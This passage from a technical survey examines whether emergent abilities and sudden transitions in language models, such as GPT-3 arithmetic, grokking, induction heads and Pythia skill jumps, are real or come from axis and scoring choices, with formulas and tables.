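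The evidence for the spike that Wei points to is also thin, because it depends heavily on one model. Carter notes that there is only one model of each size, and that separately trained models of the same size would probably score somewhat differently. The prompt also affects scores. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no worked examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. The gain per added billion parameters increases after 6.7 billion in all three cases, but the height of the spike varies a great deal.

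### Could small models have predicted the result?

Smith claims in Mind Matters that small models allow perfect prediction, but the sampling error described earlier would have hidden his straight line even if it had been exactly true. To detect the 0.27-point rise between 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters with a margin of two standard errors, researchers would have to give each model roughly 200,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, they would estimate the slope at 0.3 points per billion parameters, plus or minus 2.2. If they extended that line to 100 billion parameters, the error would exceed 200 points.

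Scores on the arithmetic tests should be easier to predict because they start close to zero, where the sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.2 points for a score of 0.9% on 2,000 questions. Carter fitted an exponential curve to the scores of the six smallest models on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test and predicted an accuracy of 5.43% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The actual score was 7.1%, which made his forecast almost a quarter too low. He considered this close enough to refute the claim that the increase was unpredictable.

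The table below extends this test to the scores in GPT-3's appendix, showing what four simple curves predict when fitted to the six smallest models. The power law and the exponential are straight-line fits to the logarithm of the score.

| Curve fitted to the six smallest models | 2-digit addition, 13 billion | 2-digit addition, 175 billion | 3-digit addition, 13 billion | 3-digit addition, 175 billion |
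|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 12% | 18% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Power law | 15% | 47% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Straight line on a linear axis | 22% | over 100% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Exponential | 60% | over 100% | 3.8% | over 100% |
| Measured score | 55.5% | 100% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

The exponential comes close on two-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, so the small models' scores did give some indication of the larger model's score. But the forecast drops from 60% to a little under 40% if the exponential is fitted to the scores themselves instead of their logarithms. On three-digit addition, even the exponential predicts less than half the measured score, and it passes 100% at about 30 billion parameters, so it can't be used to predict the largest model's score.

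Carter's forecast also undermines his claim that growth was constant on a linear axis. If an exponential curve correctly describes the scores, growth accelerated as parameters were added. The straight line he also proposes gives much lower forecasts when fitted only to the small models. Carter fitted his exponential after the 13-billion-parameter result was known, but a forecaster in 2020 would have needed a reason to choose that curve before seeing the result.

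Wei argues that the smaller models' results are flat, so extrapolating them cannot predict the rise. He adds that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. The three-digit scores largely support him, since 13 billion parameters is just under twice 6.7 billion and all four curves fall well short. However, the smaller models' results were not completely flat. The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered 18 of the 2,000 additions correctly, while random guessing among the roughly 2,000 possible sums would get about one right. Memorization could explain most of those 18, because the training data contained 17 of the problems. But the same model also got 21 subtractions right, and the training data contained only two of the subtraction problems, too few for memorization to explain the score, so some ability to subtract was already measurable before the spike.

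A flat average can also hide trends that a forecaster could use. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to forecast where the overall score will begin to climb. Their method needs information about the difficulty of the questions, which redrawing the horizontal axis does not provide.

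### Sudden, unpredictable or different in kind

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities combines three claims: that performance rises suddenly past a threshold, that nobody could have predicted the rise from smaller models, and that the model's behaviour changes in kind. Critics tend to treat evidence against the first claim as evidence against all three. Smith, for example, concludes directly from the shape of his curve that there is no qualitative change and that prediction is easy.

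The choice of horizontal axis mostly affects how sudden a gain looks. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis moves the points sideways without changing their heights or order, so scores still rise, fall or stay flat between the same models. Wei cites tasks on which performance falls as models grow and then rises sharply, and no change of horizontal axis could remove that reversal. But the axis can change where a rise looks steepest. For three-digit addition, that is between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis and between 13 billion and 175 billion on a logarithmic one.

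Later accounts focus more on scoring than on the axis. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describe the central dispute as whether the jumps are real or an artifact of the metric. Both refer to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that all-or-nothing scores make gradual improvement look abrupt.

The axis affects predictability only indirectly. Both charts contain the same numbers, so a statistical forecast need not depend on the axis, but a reader who extends the line with a ruler will get different answers. For the largest model's score on three-digit addition, a straight line through the small models' scores reaches 1.5% on a logarithmic axis and 17% on a linear one. Both are far below the actual 80.4%, but the logarithmic chart makes the result more surprising. Explaining a jump after the fact doesn't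 make the next one predictable either. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work on scoring doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly.

Changing the axis does not change whether an ability is different in kind. Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" as physicists do, for cases where a system reorganizes so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, can describe water by its pressure and total mass without tracking molecules. Krakauer and colleagues do not require the change to be abrupt. Berti and colleagues likewise conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. They look instead for a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the ability, and note that researchers have yet to apply this test to most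 of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

An experiment with the GPT-3 family shows that behaviour can pass through distinct stages while a continuous measure improves smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right answers almost no probability. Larger ones recognized that the questions were about presidents but favoured George Washington for both, and only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size. The experiment doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence because it examined the models' answers and not their internal mechanisms, but the difference between confusing the two presidents and telling them apart doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

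## Grokking and other transitions within one training run

The GPT-3 family gave researchers only eight data points. A single training run can give hundreds, because researchers can save many checkpoints of the same network. Grokking, or late generalization, is the best-known sudden change within a training run, and its best-known chart shows training steps on a logarithmic axis.

### The original experiment

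Power and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their famous example was division modulo 97, where every answer wraps around to a number from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no information about which numbers were large or close together. The researchers trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and kept the other half, the validation set, for testing.

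The network was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It memorized the training equations by step 1,000 but did not master the validation equations until near step one million. Its validation accuracy stayed close to chance, about 1%, until step 100,000. Its loss on the validation equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so the network got worse by one measure while its accuracy hardly moved.

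On a logarithmic axis 100 millimetres wide, running from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the plateau from step 1,000 to step 100,000 takes up 33 millimetres and the rise after it takes up 17. On a linear axis of the same width, the plateau takes up 10 millimetres and the rise 90.

The logarithmic axis has an advantage here, since a linear one would squeeze the memorization into the first tenth of a millimetre. The time networks take to generalize in these experiments also varies by large multiples. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table and found that removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five percent makes the wait five to eight times as long.

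### How long the rise takes

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, measured the published chart and found that the rise fills between about 80% and 95% of the training steps, depending on where it is taken to start and end. Step counts from Power and colleagues support his estimate. A rise from step 100,000 to step one million takes up 90% of the run. Counting from step 200,000 gives 80%, and counting from step 50,000, to include the first slight gains, gives 95%. Over the 900,000 steps, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.1 percentage points per 10,000 steps.

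The delay is real whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic. A network that improved steadily from the first step would have reached about 10% accuracy by step 100,000, but this one was still near chance by then. The experiment therefore shows late generalization, but not fast generalization.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which drew a similar complaint, attributes the delay in grokking to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights (the parameters that multiply its internal signals). Plotted against the weight norm, training loss is L-shaped and stays low once the norm is large enough, while test loss is U-shaped and is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data without generalizing, and it generalizes only once its weights have shrunk. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced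 grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task Power and colleagues had used.

Hobbhahn (2022) described the work in *Paper+Summary*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A commenter objected that the logarithmic step axis made grokking look far more sudden than it was and made the change in the weight norm look smoother. The commenter posted charts with linear axes for five runs on addition modulo 113, each with a different random seed.

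The slope identity explains how one axis can have both effects. In a 40,000-step run, a logarithmic axis starting at step 1 makes changes before about step 3,800 look gentler than they do on a linear axis, and later changes look steeper. Networks on this addition task typically generalize at around step 10,000, where the logarithmic axis makes a rise look about 2.6 times as steep. The remark about the weight norm can hold only for changes early in the run.

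### Faster grokking with weight decay

Pope grants that grokking can be sudden, most often when training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the famous run to emphasize how late generalization can begin, although they used it in most of their other experiments. Pope attributes the network's eventual recovery to rounding errors in the loss calculation, which cause occasional abnormal updates and so act as a weak substitute for weight decay.

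In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a run with weight decay in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was also one epoch, or pass through the training data. They divide the 40,000 epochs of training into three phases and a final stable period.

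| Phase | Epochs | Share of the run | Share of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | 3.5% | 68% |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 20% | 18% |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 11.5% | 4% |
| Stable | 14,000–40,000 | 65% | 10% |

The test loss drops during cleanup, so the drop takes at most 4,600 epochs, or 11.5% of training. A logarithmic axis makes that phase about three times narrower, but the phase is fairly narrow on a linear axis too. Pope's criticism of the original chart therefore doesn't apply to this run, where the drop took half as long as the wait before it. In the division experiment, the rise took about nine times as long as the wait.

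The share of training is a poor way to compare runs, though, because it depends on when the researchers stop. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped at epoch 14,000, cleanup would have filled 33% of the run. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes another network trained on addition modulo 113, which had nearly memorized its training examples by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. Training stopped there, so the rise in test accuracy could have filled as much as 59% of the run. In a run of 40,000 steps, the same rise would have filled less than 3%.

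### Gradual changes inside the network

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. A sum of 113 or more wraps around, as an angle does after a full turn. The network does this at five frequencies, meaning that the numbers go round the circle at five different speeds. It then combines the results to pick one answer.

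Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers went back to earlier checkpoints and removed everything else from the network's output. The loss calculated from what remained began to fall during circuit formation, while the ordinary test loss was still flat. Removing only the five frequencies hurt performance on the training examples more and more over the same period, which suggests that the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the general method. The network had built most of that method before its test loss dropped.

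Some internal changes did speed up at the end, during cleanup. The network concentrated its weights on a few frequencies much more quickly than before, and the sum of the squared weights, which had been falling smoothly, began to fall sharply. Because that sharp drop came after epoch 9,400, a logarithmic axis would make it look steeper. The commenter on *Omnigrok* described the opposite effect for the norm.

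*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on a simpler task. A network was trained on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to classify whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits didn't affect the answer, but the network could use them to memorize individual strings. Test loss dropped sharply, but most of the weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one. The drop came when weight decay had removed the last connections to the 27 irrelevant digits.

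These measurements show that gradual changes can lead up to an abrupt one, but they don't give an early warning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies from the finished network and had no general way to predict when the test loss would drop.

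### Induction heads

Language models change abruptly early in training, when they form induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

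*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared when induction heads form with when models develop in-context learning, the ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones better. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) until the model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed between the same two points in training.

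For large models, the window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, which implies a run of roughly 250 billion tokens. On a linear axis 100 millimetres long, the window would be about 1 millimetre wide. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, starting at the first step, it would be about 6 millimetres wide. The change looks more sudden on the linear axis because it comes so early in a long run.

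The pace of learning is a fairer measure. Olsson and colleagues report that more than 75% of the final in-context learning formed inside the window. The window is as long as all the training before it, so the average gain per token was at least three times as large inside it as before. After the window, the gain stopped. The acceleration was real, but a threefold increase is much less dramatic than the nearly vertical line on a linear chart of the full run.

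The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, spaced at doublings of the step count, and most of their charts have a logarithmic axis. The evidence from small models is better. Olsson and colleagues trained models of one to six layers for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The change appeared between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so it took at most a fifth of the run and covered up to 40 checkpoints. It also shows up as a bump in the training loss, which briefly falls faster than it had just before. During the rest of training, the loss falls more and more slowly.

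The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still increasing during the first 1.5 billion tokens, but an experiment with the models' architecture makes it unlikely that this alone caused the change. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. When the researchers modified the attention heads so that one layer was enough, one-layer models also went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified ones trained in the same way.

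How long a model takes to reach a change is separate from how fast the change happens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the input length quadruples this time, which moves the change 0.6 of a decade to the right on a logarithmic axis.

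### Word statistics in a small transformer

Hong and Hong looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained their small Shakespeare model for 600 epochs with five random seeds and sampled text from it during training. They split the text into windows of 21 words and counted how many words in each window also appeared in Shakespeare. If correct words occurred at random, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. Two measures of the difference from that distribution changed abruptly between epochs 230 and 250, an interval covering 3.3% of the run. The same interval would be about two and a half times narrower on a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1, so the linear axis did not exaggerate how abrupt the change was.

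Other results in the study suggest a slower transition. At epoch 250 the most frequent outputs were still a mixture of fragments and short real words such as "to" and "is". Words such as "you" and "the" were firmly established only by epoch 350. The number of distinct correct words grew quickly from epoch 250 to epoch 400, a quarter of the run. Hong and Hong also say the epoch-350 checkpoint coincides with the abrupt changes, which they elsewhere place at epochs 230–250. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's output reorganized partway through training, but much weaker evidence that it did so within 20 epochs.

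### Sudden skills in Pythia models

The narrowest transitions come from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, in which Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained each of five model sizes ten times, using a different random seed each time. In one task, the model was given a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Other tasks included continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

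The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct token. In the runs they plotted, this probability stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. An all-or-nothing score did not create these jumps, because a probability can rise by any amount. Checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so such a jump took at most 0.7% of the run and would look almost vertical on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

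The timing varied a great deal between seeds. Larger models generally learned to repeat the string earlier, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after a jump. They recorded the later model's attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head drew on each part of the input, and imposed them on heads in the earlier model. Doing this for up to 16 heads, with the rest of the earlier model unchanged, recovered most of the missing performance. So the earlier model already had nearly everything it needed for the task except the right attention patterns. The researchers chose the heads that most raised the probability of the correct output on the same example, so the result doesn't show that those 16 heads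 are responsible for the skill in general.

The jumps also occur on single examples. Different strings in the repetition task became solvable at different training steps, even within one model. The average over many strings would therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them, so a smooth benchmark score can hide many abrupt changes. The study tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether harder skills in larger models appear in the same way.

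### Drawn and real suddenness

Linear and logarithmic axes both make some changes look quicker than others for reasons unrelated to the network. The ratio between the length of a rise and the length of the wait before it is a more useful comparison, because it doesn't depend on the axis or on when training stops. The table below uses the widest intervals that the reported results suggest, except for the word statistics, where it uses the narrow interval that Hong and Hong emphasize.

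| Transition | Interval | Length of rise ÷ wait before it | Share of the run | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking on division, no weight decay | steps 100,000–1,000,000 | 9 | 90% | 17% |
| Induction heads, small models | steps 1,000–3,000 | 2 | 20% | 12% |
| Grokking on addition, run ending at step 1,939 | steps 800–1,939 | 1.4 | 59% | 12% |
| Induction heads, large models | 2.5–5 billion tokens | 1 | about 1% | about 6% |
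| Grokking on addition, run ending at step 40,000 | steps 9,400–14,000 | 0.5 | 11.5% | 4% |
| Word statistics, Shakespeare model | epochs 230–250 | 0.09 | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The original grokking run has by far the slowest rise of the six relative to its wait. Its rise is also the widest on a logarithmic axis, so the chart is accurate, but it would be a mistake to read 17 millimetres out of 100 as a short time, because they represent nine tenths of the training. Someone watching that run would have had hundreds of thousands of steps to notice accuracy climbing. The Pythia jumps are fast relative to their wait. A skill that appears at step 50,000 within a single 1,000-step interval has a rise no longer than about a fiftieth of its wait, and someone testing every checkpoint would see no warning in the model's answers.

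Experiments can also show whether a flat stretch and a jump come from the network rather than the axis, by changing the training and keeping the axis the same. Pearce and colleagues found that with enough weight decay, training and test loss fell together, so the delay disappeared. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to learn which few digits of a binary string determined each digit of the output. Without help, the networks made no visible progress for long periods and then improved in jumps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct digits, the networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Since the step axis was the same, the plateaus and jumps must have come from the search for the right attention patterns.

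## How the choice of score moves and bends the curve

A curve can also look sudden because of its vertical axis. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute most of the published jumps to all-or-nothing scores. In their model, though, strict scoring moves the rise to the right on a logarithmic horizontal axis and leaves its width unchanged, so the curve doesn't get steeper.

### From token loss to exact match

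The argument starts with the loss on a single token of the correct answer. Suppose this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{loss per token} = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^a,$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

$$p = e^{-(c/N)^a},$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Exact match gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of this is

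$$p^L = e^{-L(c/N)^a}.$$

A model that gets each token right half the time gets a five-token answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per token the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent, and they use the power law only as an illustration. Zhao and Ren apply the same formula to a chain of reasoning steps. They define the chance of success at each step given that the earlier steps succeeded, so they don't need to assume independence, but they still assume that every step is equally hard.

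Schaeffer and colleagues propose using token edit distance instead, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its average is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it improves linearly with $p$.

### What longer answers do on each axis

The effect of answer length follows from the paper's formula, although the calculation below is not in the paper. A model reaches an exact-match score of $f$ when

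$$N = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln(1/f)}\right)^{1/a}.$$

Dividing the value of $N$ at 90% by the value at 10% cancels both $c$ and $L$, so the 10–90 ratio is $21.9^{1/a}$ for answers of any length. Increasing the length from one token to $L$ tokens only multiplies the value of $N$ at each point on the curve by $L^{1/a}$. With $a = 1$, one-token and five-token answers compare as follows.

| | $L = 1$ | $L = 5$ |
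|---|---|---|
| Parameters at a 10% score | 0.43 $c$ | 2.2 $c$ |
| Parameters at a 90% score | 9.5 $c$ | 47 $c$ |
| 10–90 ratio | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Width on a logarithmic axis (decades) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 10–90 difference | 9.1 $c$ | 45 $c$ |

Requiring a five-token answer instead of a one-token answer makes the ability appear later. On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves 0.7 of a decade to the right and keeps its shape. Both curves are steepest at a score of 37%, where they rise at 85 percentage points per decade. On a linear axis, the five-token curve is five times as wide, so each added parameter raises the score by less.

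Zhao and Ren write that longer chains produce sharper apparent thresholds, which is true if the horizontal axis shows the success rate per step, $q$. The score on an $r$-step task is $q^r$, and its slope is $rq^{r-1}$, which approaches $r$ as $q$ approaches 1. But $q$ approaches 1 more and more slowly as the model grows, and under the power law this slowing exactly cancels the steeper slope.

The cancellation does not always occur. If the success rate per token instead follows the saturating curve with $B = 1$, lengthening the answer from one token to five sharpens the score's curve, lowering the 10–90 ratio from 81 to 27. Longer answers lower it further, but never below 21.9. This limit depends on how the success rate per token grows.

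The average share of correct tokens is $p$, the same as the exact-match score for a one-token answer. In this model, replacing exact match with partial credit based on the share of correct tokens therefore shifts the curve to the left on a logarithmic axis without making it any less steep.

The apparent width of the rise depends on $a$. If the loss on a task's answers fell as slowly as the overall loss in Kaplan and colleagues' law, with an exponent of 0.05, exact match would take 27 decades of compute to go from 10% to 90%. A jump is visible only if the loss on the answers falls far faster than the loss on text in general, and the choice of score doesn't affect how fast that loss falls.

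### Why the shifted curve looks flat and then sudden

A chart shows only the models that somebody trained. Suppose they run from 0.1$c$ to 10$c$ parameters, again with $a = 1$.

| Parameters | One-token answers | Five-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 $c$ | 0.005% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ % |
| 0.3 $c$ | 3.6% | 0.000006% |
| $c$ | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3 $c$ | 72% | 19% |
| 10 $c$ | 90% | 61% |

For five-token answers, the score stays below 1% across the left half of a logarithmic chart and climbs to 61% in the right half. The one-token curve also has a flat stretch, but most of it lies beyond the left edge. On a chart from 0.5$c$ to 50$c$, the five-token curve would look exactly as the one-token curve does here. On a linear axis from zero to 10$c$, the stretch below 1% would take up a tenth of the width.

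The test's limited resolution hides the rest of the lower bend. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test can't measure differences smaller than one divided by the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, true scores of 0.000006% and 2 × 10⁻²⁰% will both almost certainly appear as zero, although the first is hundreds of trillions of times higher.

Adding questions to a test moves the visible start of the curve only slightly to the left. With $a = 1$, halving a model's size squares its score, so if a model scores 0.1%, one half its size scores 0.0001%. Increasing the test from 1,000 questions to a million would therefore shift the visible start by only 0.3 of a decade.

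### Schaeffer and colleagues' tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed flat for a long stretch and then jumped. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that every model beat chance even under exact match. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. The evidence for smoothness is weaker than it appears, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next.

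The second set of tests covered BIG-Bench. An existing "emergence score" divides the total change in performance across a model family by the typical change from one model to the next. It uses the order of the models but not the distances between them, so the choice of horizontal axis can't affect it. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence by this measure. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps could be due to chance, given more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families.

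The formula $p^L$ doesn't apply to multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. If a model's probability for the correct option rises gradually from 20% to 30%, its score on that question can jump from 0 to 1 when that option becomes the most probable. The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring the squared error in the probabilities. On the tasks where LaMDA models had shown emergence under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

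Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images but appeared to jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a short series correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of score can create a jump, but they can't establish that it created the jumps in language models.

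### Measuring scores near zero

A more direct way to examine the flat stretch is to keep the strict score and measure it more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice, and its score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

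The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. On other tasks, it showed steady progress where ordinary tests would give only zeros. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on programming, questions about dates and guessing films from emoji. On all three, $\log(-\log(\text{score}))$ fell in nearly a straight line against $\log N$. The exact-match formula predicts this line, with slope $-a$, and longer answers raise the line without changing its slope.

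A forecast based on the smaller models predicted that the largest model would score 5.987% on the programming problems, and it scored 5.990%. The forecast for the emoji task was 19% too high. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so even the accurate forecast extrapolated only a short distance.

Progress accelerated relative to the straight line on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. The other three lacked usable scores for the smallest models. Hu and colleagues also proved that multi-step reasoning cannot cause such acceleration if each step follows the power law. When the steps improve at different rates, the easy ones make growth fast at first, then the hardest one slows it. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may contain several mechanisms for a task, with a faster-improving one taking over as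 size increases, but they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

The same check on GPT-3's three-digit addition scores gives an exponent $a$ of about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 0.94 between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. A single power law combined with exact match therefore can't produce the whole curve, however many tokens each answer has.

The change in slope may come from memorized answers rather than a real acceleration in the ability to add. If the steeper law held for smaller models too, the 2.7-billion-parameter model would have scored about 0.002% and probably got none of the 2,000 sums right. It got 15 right, few enough that it could have memorized all of those answers. The ability to add could then follow the steeper law at every size, with memorized answers hiding it in the smaller models' scores. The published scores are consistent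 with both explanations.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their original paper and called it incomplete. They argued that exact match might explain why final answers suddenly become correct, but not why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than random. They also compared scores with loss on six BIG-Bench tasks for LaMDA models. The scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² operations while the loss improved, which supports the view that scores hide progress. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve itself bent at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply.

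On the three multiple-choice tasks, the improvement in loss was partly misleading. Loss fell on wrong answers as well as right ones because larger models made fewer extreme predictions, and the two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A smoother curve can therefore reflect a model becoming less overconfident before it gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give credit for partly correct text, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. Performance on three tasks still rose sharply at the same scale. Part of this evidence is weakened because partial credit doesn't guarantee a proportional score. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE falls steeply when the error rate per token goes from 5% to 10%.

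In his later blog post, Wei gives an example that avoids this problem. When LaMDA models converted text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink that would have been hard to predict. The transitions inside Pythia training runs are similar, because the probability of the correct token jumped. Wu and Lo tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option. Performance on a set of questions in Persian improved smoothly, but performance on arithmetic and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, still rose sharply, so scoring accounts for some published jumps but not others.

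Wei's other reply is that exact match is often what people care about. A model that answers 37 when asked for 15 + 23 has not done the task, even though 37 is close to 38. That is a good reason to report exact match, but a weaker argument that the ability emerges suddenly, because the model may have been improving over several tenfold increases in compute before the score rose. The threshold is real for someone who needs the right answer, but the hidden improvement matters more to someone trying to predict when models will reach it, provided that they can measure that improvement.

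### Pretraining loss as the horizontal axis

Compute is an indirect measure of how much a model has learned, since two models trained with the same amount can end up with different losses. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of model size.

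Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained with both.

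The Brier score began to improve before the threshold, but until the loss reached 2.2 it was no better than 0.75, the score for guessing uniformly among four options. The same comparison is a useful check on Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA result, because a falling Brier score shows skill only once it beats the score for guessing.

Du and colleagues describe the rise after the threshold as gradual, so their evidence supports a late start but not a fast climb. They could also have missed very small gains before the threshold, because the standard error on MMLU's 14,042 questions is about 0.4 percentage points at 25% accuracy.

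Loss isn't a neutral axis for judging steepness either. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, ten times the compute lowers a loss of 2.2 by 0.24, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by a further 0.21. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore takes up almost the same width on a loss axis, which makes the axis look much like a reversed logarithmic compute axis. Plotting against loss puts models of different sizes on one curve, but losses from different training texts or tokenizers are not comparable.

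Du and colleagues convert their threshold into a model size. If $\eta$ is the loss at which an ability begins and $\ell_\infty$ is the floor under the loss, the ability appears at

$$N = N_0(\eta-\ell_\infty)^{-1/\alpha},$$

where $N_0$ and $\alpha$ come from the power law for loss. Small exponents make this conversion fragile. If compute follows the same form with an exponent of 0.05, misjudging $\eta-\ell_\infty$ by 5% changes the predicted compute by a factor of about 2.7.

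### Predicting scores from smoother measures

Wei left open whether researchers could predict a large model's loss from small models and then convert it into an exact-match score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this two-stage method against a direct fit between compute and accuracy. Their formula for accuracy $Q$ at compute $C$ is

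$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^\alpha}.$$

This is the exact-match formula with compute in place of parameters, and the constant $A$ includes the answer length. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scored zero.

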